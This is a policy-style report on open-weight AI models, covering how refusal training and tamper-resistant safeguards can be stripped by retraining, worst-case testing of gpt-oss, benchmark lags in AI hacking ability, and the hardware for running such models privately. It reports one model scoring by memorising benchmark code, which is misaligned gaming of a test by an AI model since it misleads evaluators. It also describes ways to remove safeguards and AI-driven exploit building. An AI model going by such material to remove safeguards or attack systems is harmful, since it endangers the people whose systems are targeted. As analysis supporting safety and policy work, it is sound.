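A filter on the pretraining text also can't remove skills that a model later learns from practice. According to Axios, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding security flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai could have left out that practice, but general programming exercises may teach some of the same skill.

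If filtering becomes reliable, an open-weight model could match a hosted one in most respects but not on biological weapons, and the third step of the six-step argument would fail for that harm. There is no comparable prospect for hacking. Filtering also affects only the models of developers who use it, so someone looking for help with a weapon will pick the most capable model whose developer didn't filter. To prevent this, filtering would have to become normal among all the leading open-weight developers, including those in China.

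### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can instead try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. They usually do this during training, by repeatedly simulating someone retraining the model for harmful use and adjusting the weights so that this retraining fails or takes longer. In a related approach, called unlearning, developers try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model.

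*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack setup could defeat the protection, and warned that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. Attackers can keep adjusting their methods until they find one that works, including one the developer did not think to test.

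Özcan and colleagues report complaints that these methods damage useful abilities or that people find ways around them. The complaints are connected because a developer has to block harmful retraining while allowing the rest, and attackers and honest customers use the same techniques. Companies choose open-weight models partly because they can adapt them, so a model that resisted all retraining would lose much of its appeal. Özcan and colleagues still think it is far too early to give up on the approach.

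Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard in the weights can be permanent. They write that an attacker with enough data and retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this onerous. If a developer raised the cost of removing them from $4,400 to $400,000, hobbyists and most criminals would give up. But if one well-funded group paid the $400,000 and published the result, everyone else could have the stripped model for free. The safeguards therefore have to cost more to remove than any group willing to publish the result would spend. Safeguards on hosted models don't have to be as strong, because the provider can still repair the model after someone publishes a jailbreak.

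### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tried to find out how much harm they could then do. The company had delayed the release in July for more safety testing.

For the tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. This goes further than stripping, which removes refusals without adding skill.

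The resulting models did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss added little or no hacking capability and perhaps a little biology capability. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the weights.

The gap to the hosted models was sometimes very small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models on the test, both hosted and open-weight, came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. The case for release therefore rested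 more on similar models already being public, and on OpenAI's judgement that o3 wasn't dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, than on gpt-oss being weak.

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, because withholding gpt-oss would not have removed DeepSeek's models from anyone's computer. But the comparison can fail over a series of releases. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, yet the total increase may still be large. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's test for using a shifting baseline and lacking outside oversight. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

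Nobody can be sure that OpenAI found the worst case, either. Its researchers had more skill and computing power than most attackers, but attackers have had longer, and they can combine the model with tools that didn't exist in 2025. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. If someone discovered a worse case later, OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model. When it found in April 2025 that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it went back to the earlier version. It can't replace the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded. The model was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their survey.

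Worst-case testing works as a safeguard only when the results are reassuring. A developer who finds that a model is dangerous once its refusals are removed has to withhold the weights, remove the dangerous ability, or publish anyway. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does not release versions it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger. Meta still makes that decision itself, and another developer may judge the same danger acceptable.

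### What researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which bear on whether a safeguard could survive release. One is model size, because larger models can learn from fewer mentions of a fact, so a filter that misses a few documents might protect a small model but fail on a large one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many. Nobody yet knows how much stricter the filtering must be for larger models.

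Filtering is also difficult because developers train on text in many languages, and a filter that works well in English may miss the same information in another language. Experiments with filters are slow and expensive, because a developer may discover that a filter failed only at the end of a long training run. The developer would then have to start again, which a company racing to release a model has little reason to do.

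Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of evidence, none of which states it outright. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from documents that a filter correctly judged harmless. They know of no theory that predicts which abilities a model will gain from a given body of text.

The survey also covers staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through its own servers or to selected partners and publishes the weights later. This lets the developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change the model or cancel the release, but it doesn't make the weights harder to alter once they are published. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access while it held back the weights for two weeks. That is little time to discover a dangerous use, and not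 enough to retrain a large model from filtered data.

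## How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Users can remove refusal training from a model once they have its weights, so safeguards on hosted models can keep a capability from a determined misuser only until an open-weight model has it too. Most recent estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind hosted ones, and the estimates differ largely because the testers measured different things.

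### How to measure the lag

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest hosted model that did about as well, and subtract the release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. If the earliest hosted model with about the same score is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, the lag is four months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the lag in general capability at about three months up to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. These figures average over many skills, and a model can be much closer to the frontier in some than in others.

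Two government institutes measured GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, while CAISI also tested software engineering, science and mathematics. They got different lags for the same model:

| What the institute tested | Hosted model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
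| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All subjects together (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |

Some tests are too easy to show a lag. On one set of school mathematics competition problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 99.5%. Mythos Preview may be far better at mathematics, but scores this close to 100% can't show much of a difference. The gap was much larger on PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

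CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

A model may have already seen the material used in a public test. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had memorised much of the original code. Its memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them it had already found the flaw. Irregular has seen hosted models use memorised code too. Memory therefore raises the scores of both open-weight and hosted models, and it distorts the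 measured lag only when one model remembers more than the other.

The measured lag also depends on how much testers do to bring out each model's full ability. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI ran its capability tests with the hosted models' outer safeguards switched off, because blocked requests would have lowered those models' scores and made the lag look shorter than it was.

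The length of the lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For someone who wants to run a model locally, the lag ends when the weights come out.

### AISI's tests of hacking

AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. It sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

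GLM-5.2 kept up with the February models at all four difficulty levels, so its score did not come only from the easy tasks, although eight tasks is a small sample for judging expert skill. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These pairings stayed the same when AISI checked them on a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

The long test uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work out the rest of the attack on its own. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

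GLM-5.2 progressed about as efficiently as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. AISI's headline range of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro trailed by more than that on this network.

AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a plan that has run for many hours. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark favours a broader explanation, that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than hosted ones. The wider gap on long attacks fits his view, but it would also appear if a developer had trained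 its model less on long tasks.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which partly makes up for a lower success rate if failed attempts do them no harm. AISI warns that real costs may vary because it did not buy access to the open-weight models from their developers.

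AISI found that the lag had shrunk. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in its internal tests. It did not publish those tests in detail, and the newer figure is based on two models. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four over a similar period. Open-weight models may have caught up faster in hacking than in other subjects, but there is too little data to be confident of a trend in either.

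AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best from the open-weight models, so the study probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks have no defenders, and actions that would set off an alarm have no consequences. AISI also says that the lag in other subjects can't be inferred from a study of hacking. That leaves a large gap in the evidence on biological weapons, where a short lag could matter most.

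### Whether open-weight models could follow the jump of April 2026

AISI's figure is the age of the hosted models that GLM-5.2 had matched, not a forecast of how long open-weight developers will take to match the newest ones. The difference mattered a lot in July 2026 because two hosted models from April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and GLM-5.2 had matched only earlier models.

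Kimi K3 was the first major open-weight release after AISI's study. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the American models.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model gets a copy of the software containing the flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can, earning credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the best American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the top level, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average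 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps on the network in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable hosted models had done so six and seven times out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to say how often Kimi K3 would succeed, since one success is compatible with a true rate of 2% or 40%. But that success shows that the model can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without human help, once someone has given it a way in. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

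The institutes called their assessment preliminary and did not express the gap in months. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

GLM-5.3 did much better. When Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari. That difference could easily be due to chance. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, as KrASIA reports, and held back the weights for about two weeks.

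Anthropic's own test of attacks on compiled programs was harder. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, again too close to separate them. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, as did GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Four successes are few, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 had gained an ability that other leading open-weight models lacked.

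If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the lag was four to five months, counted from April to the release of the weights in late August. CAISI, which does not compete with Z.ai, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

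Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3 on unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious page.

In a cheaper demonstration, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and it combined the two into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. So someone with access to Flash doesn't need much money to turn published flaws into an attack, at least in a case like this one. The result is weaker evidence that Flash can find new flaws, because the researchers had told it where to look.

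### Why GLM-5.3 still trails the frontier

By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Mythos Preview was no longer the best hosted model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CAISI had earlier scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently, so GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview can only be compared roughly, but their scores agree with Anthropic's finding that the two models are close. Mythos 5's higher score also shows how much hosted models had improved by August.

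GLM-5.3 appears to have no lag on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for it, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench is the better guide to what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it.

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could plan and carry out whole attacks, using 13 scenarios built from real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another Irregular assessment, but The Straits Times notes that the two tests were not identical.

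According to Pogorelec, Irregular had already seen a similar progression in hosted models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 matches GPT-5.2 on these scenarios, the lag is about eight months, twice CAISI's estimate. It may instead match a later model in that progression, which would make the lag shorter.

When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these published fixes to develop attacks on the current version (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a web page read a file on the visitor's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours.

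Ament and colleagues had first spent more than $100,000 building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials. They spent about the same amount again on Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed. They don't regard that failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

The experiment did not include a hosted model, so it does not measure how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. It does show how much preparation can matter. If attackers prepare that thoroughly, open-weight models may reach a dangerous level sooner than standard tests suggest. But better preparation also helps hosted models, so the lag may not change.

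### From months to the length of tasks

Researchers often describe a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. With some assumptions, they can convert a lag in months into a difference in task length.

Suppose the length of task that the best hosted model can do doubles every *d* months. A model that is *L* months behind is then *L*/*d* doublings behind, so the longest tasks it can do are 2^(−*L*/*d*) times as long as the hosted model's.

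If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model that trails the best hosted model by four months can do tasks about 55% as long (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55). With a seven-month lag, the figure is about 36%. So if the best hosted model can complete a task that takes a person ten hours, the open-weight model can complete one that takes about 5.5 hours with a four-month lag, or about 3.6 hours with a seven-month lag.

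The faster hosted models improve, the more a lag of a few months matters. If task length doubles every three months, the same lags give 40% and 20%. If it doubles every seven months, they give 67% and 50%.

The formula also assumes steady progress, but AISI saw large jumps in April 2026. Just after such a jump, an open-weight model is further behind than the formula implies, and it may then catch up in a single release, as GLM-5.3 did on some tests. The formula uses the same lag for tasks of every length, whereas AISI measured a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. Using the lag from short tasks would therefore overstate an open-weight model's ability to carry out long attacks.

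Models can sometimes finish longer tasks than they usually manage. Kimi K3 usually stopped about halfway through "The Last Ones", but it once finished an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. A person can also help a model when it gets stuck. If an open-weight model handles tasks half as long as a hosted one does, it may therefore be much more than half as useful to a skilled attacker, but much less than half as useful to someone who can't tell where it went wrong.

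### Copying hosted models

Open-weight developers can shorten the lag through distillation, training their models on the answers of another model. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. If open-weight developers can copy a hosted model as soon as it is available, its owner pays for much of the research that helps them catch up.

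Sources disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original, but can appear to do so on selected tests. The blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* replies that this is no longer always true. Its example is GLM-5.1, an earlier model that Z.ai allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6. The evidence is a single private test, run by one group, in which GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws.

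The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so a developer that collects Claude's answers will get many about ordinary programming and very few about hacking. If so, hosted safeguards keep dangerous answers out of other developers' training data, besides stopping individual users, and this lengthens the lag in the subjects the safeguards cover.

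This is plausible for Kimi K3, but it doesn't hold for open-weight models generally. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Blocking Claude's answers may slow a developer that relies on copying them, but not one that builds its own practice exercises, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

### Computing power and the choice to publish

Open-weight developers also need enough computing power to keep up. American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the best chips. Pukar Hamal, who heads SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3 came out two months later and matched an April model on some tests, so a shortage of chips had not kept Z.ai from following closely. The shortage may still keep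 Chinese developers from taking the lead. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. If he is right, Kimi K3 is little evidence of what a developer can do without them.

The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking by removing hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

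A fall of 9.5 percentage points is modest, and the model still did better than its predecessor. Based on early benchmark figures, Ament and colleagues think it might even be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of attack they tested. Moonshot also said only that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Hosted models set that frontier, so Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish a model that equals the best of them, which would reduce the lag to almost nothing.

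GLM-5.3 also remains available whatever Moonshot does. A rule that bound every Chinese developer would have a larger effect. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find security flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and its effect on the lag would depend on whether the final rules cover general-purpose models that can do these things.

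Hosted developers also affect the measured lag, because it starts when they release a model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January but releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in June. The measured lag is two months, although the open-weight developer took five months to catch up. If companies hold back their most dangerous models for longer, the measured lag could shrink even if open-weight developers take just as long to catch up.

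## What it takes to run a capable model privately

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but many people who do don't have a machine that can run it. A gaming computer can run a small model. The models closest to the frontier, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, need servers that few individuals own, so anyone who wants to use them privately usually has to rent the hardware or find somebody who has it.

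### How much memory a model needs

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in fast memory. On a gaming computer this is the memory on the graphics card, and in a data centre it is the memory attached to the AI chips. A simple rule gives the amount:

memory in gigabytes (GB) = (parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

Developers commonly train models at 16 bits per parameter, but people who run them privately mostly use 4-bit versions, in which each parameter takes half a byte. At 4 bits, a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 17.5 GB for its weights, one with 320 billion needs about 160 GB, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, needs about 1,400 GB.

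The actual files are a little bigger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and often keep some parts of the model at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, lists the 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B at 19 GB. Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips, lists Kimi K3 at 1,560 GB.

Working memory mostly holds intermediate results, which the model saves for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to compute them again. They take up more room as the text gets longer. Epoch AI assumes about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), plus 2 GB for the software. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB, that leaves room for a model of about 40 billion parameters.

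The table matches four models to hardware that can hold them at 4 bits. The rental prices assume the Tom's Hardware rate of $3.79 an hour for an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory. The card's price is from August 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One RTX 5090 | Under $2,500 to buy |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | Two H200s | About $8 an hour to rent |
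| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | Four H200s | About $15 an hour to rent |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight H200s each | About $61 an hour to rent |

Kimi K3 also fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Dell lists this set-up alongside Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description.

The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, so its weights would need about 750 GB at 8 bits. Tom's Hardware gives 306 GB, but that figure fits the smaller Flash model, which has 320 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page. Eight H200s could hold the full model. Tom's Hardware says buying that much hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Renting eight H200s around the clock for a year would cost about $266,000, so a group that expected to use them constantly might prefer to buy, as in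 Saxe's example of a warehouse.

### Why some large models run fast

To write each token, a chip has to read from memory every parameter that the token uses. When a machine serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed limit is therefore set by the memory's bandwidth, meaning how much data it can deliver per second:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ (parameters used per token × bits per parameter ÷ 8)

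Older open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3 70B use all their parameters for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, that means reading about 40 GB for each token. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip can read 546 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 14 tokens a second with such a model. The Hugging Face article reports 8 to 12 tokens a second.

Most large open-weight models now use a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides most of the parameters into groups, called experts, and a small part of the model picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, which take up less than 3 GB at 4 bits each. On the same laptop chip, the model generates 40 to 60 tokens a second. The formula gives a limit of about 200, but with so few weights to read, other work takes up a larger share of the time.

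This design saves time but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion parameters per token, but the machine still needs quick access to all 2.8 trillion. Each token needs about 52 GB of weights, so if all of it had to come from a drive that reads 10 GB a second, a 500-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

Tom's Hardware estimates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented H200s would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422, assuming 100 tokens a second, and suggests that such costs may be the biggest hurdle for attackers. But most of the tokens in a long hacking task are probably input, such as source code and the results of the model's own commands. A chip can process many input tokens at once, so it handles input much faster than it generates output.

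Anthropic's Chrome demonstration with GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours on Z.ai's servers and cost $20.40. Tom's Hardware estimates that this would buy 100 to 300 million tokens, which works out at thousands of tokens a second. Doing the same work on eight rented H200s would cost about $243, roughly 12 times as much, even if they ran as fast as Z.ai's servers. This is partly because Z.ai spreads the cost of each machine over many customers, while a private user pays for all of it.

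### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantisation reduces the number of bits used to store each weight. This saves memory and lets the model generate text faster, but it rounds every weight. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number at most 16. To keep the rounding errors small, most formats split the weights into blocks and give each block its own scale. In MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight.

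Larger models lose little performance at 4 bits. In *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, Kang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Two common 4-bit formats raised it by about 3% for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, but by 9% and 29% for one with 1.7 billion. The choice of format can matter for larger models too. A Qwen model with 125 billion parameters scored 94.8% on a set of school mathematics problems with the paper's own 4-bit format and 91.0% with an existing one.

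A developer can avoid most of this loss by training the model to work with 4-bit weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in that form, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights from the first stage after pretraining. People who run these models at 4 bits use the same weights the developer tested.

Some people go below 4 bits. One programmer compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 GB by storing most of its experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. It then fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model that Anthropic used to attack Chrome, would take about 91 GB at the same average, so it would probably fit on the most expensive Apple laptop. It might no longer be capable of the attack, because models lose more quality as the number of bits falls. The Hugging Face article lists a score of 47 for DeepSeek's model on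 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, but that score is for the uncompressed version.

### Training small models on large ones

Developers can also improve a model small enough to fit on a graphics card by training it on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation.

In January 2025, DeepSeek used its open-weight model R1 to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's version scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and DeepSeek's scored 62%. DeepSeek's version needed no more memory than Alibaba's.

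The small model still has fewer parameters, so it can't store all the knowledge in the large one. It also learns best what the examples cover, and may do much worse on unfamiliar problems than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

Safeguards on hosted models can't prevent distillation from an open-weight model. Someone with a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusal training removed could generate as many answers about hacking as they could afford and train a smaller model on them.

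### The lag to a single graphics card

Epoch AI measured how far models that fit on one gaming card trail the best models of any kind. It took the best open-weight models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the later RTX 5090, fitted a line to their scores over time, and compared it with the line for the frontier. The average lag depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag |
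|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

These figures are from August 2025. Epoch AI's list of its research, *Open-weight models*, runs to 29 October 2026 and has no newer measurement for consumer hardware. Epoch's latest estimate of the lag for open-weight models of any size is four months in general ability and six to seven in hacking. If the lag on consumer hardware hasn't changed much, running a model on a single graphics card instead of a server adds only a few months to the lag on exam questions.

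The real lag was probably longer than Epoch AI's figures. The first three measures overlap, because the Intelligence Index included the other two tests. User preferences, the measure least like an exam, gave the longest lag, though small models were closing that gap. Many scores also came from full-precision models, while the size limits assume 4-bit versions.

Small models have improved since then. In April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 15 GB at 4 bits. It scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has about ten times as many parameters. Gpt-oss-120b, released eight months before Qwen3.6 27B, scored 33 and needs 63 GB.

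*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched hosted models from December 2025 to February 2026. If Osman is right, that level of ability will take about two years to move from hosted models to a gaming card, at least twice as long as Epoch AI's averages suggest.

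### How small models hold up on long tasks

None of Epoch AI's four measures tests whether a model can work on its own for hours. Scores on short questions predict this poorly, even for much larger models. In Moonshot AI's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 91.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and Kimi K3 scored 93.5%. On SWE-Marathon, a programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Kimi K3 scored 42. OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.5 matched Kimi K3 on GPQA Diamond but scored 14 on SWE-Marathon.

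Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. The simulated attack in AISI's test takes 32 steps. If a model has a 99% chance of completing each step and can't recover from a failure, it finishes about 73% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 19% of the time. Real models can retry, and a person or another model can catch some errors, but a small model is less likely to detect that something has gone wrong.

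Long answers also require more memory. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB. By its formula, that reduces the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs can reduce the cache. GLM-5.3-Flash, for instance, combines two kinds of attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) that need less memory or computation for long texts.

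On Apple's recent laptops, writing speed falls by 30% to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens, according to the Hugging Face article, and the larger models become only marginally usable beyond 64,000. The software can free up space by summarising earlier work and discarding the original. On a web research test, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 with summaries and 90.4 without them, but the software did not begin summarising until 300,000 tokens. A laptop would have to summarise much sooner and more often, with more chances to lose a detail that the attack needs.

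### Three ways to use a model privately

A person who runs a model on their own computer gets the most privacy, although the police can still search the machine if they seize it. The model also has to fit in memory, which limits a gaming card to models of roughly 40 billion parameters.

Renting a server removes that limit. Thunder Compute advertises chips from $0.35 an hour, and a few dollars more an hour buys enough memory to run GLM-5.3-Flash. The rental company knows who paid, or at least which account did, and can close the account, but it doesn't normally screen what customers ask the models they install. Setting up the server and keeping a large model running on it also takes more skill than using a chatbot.

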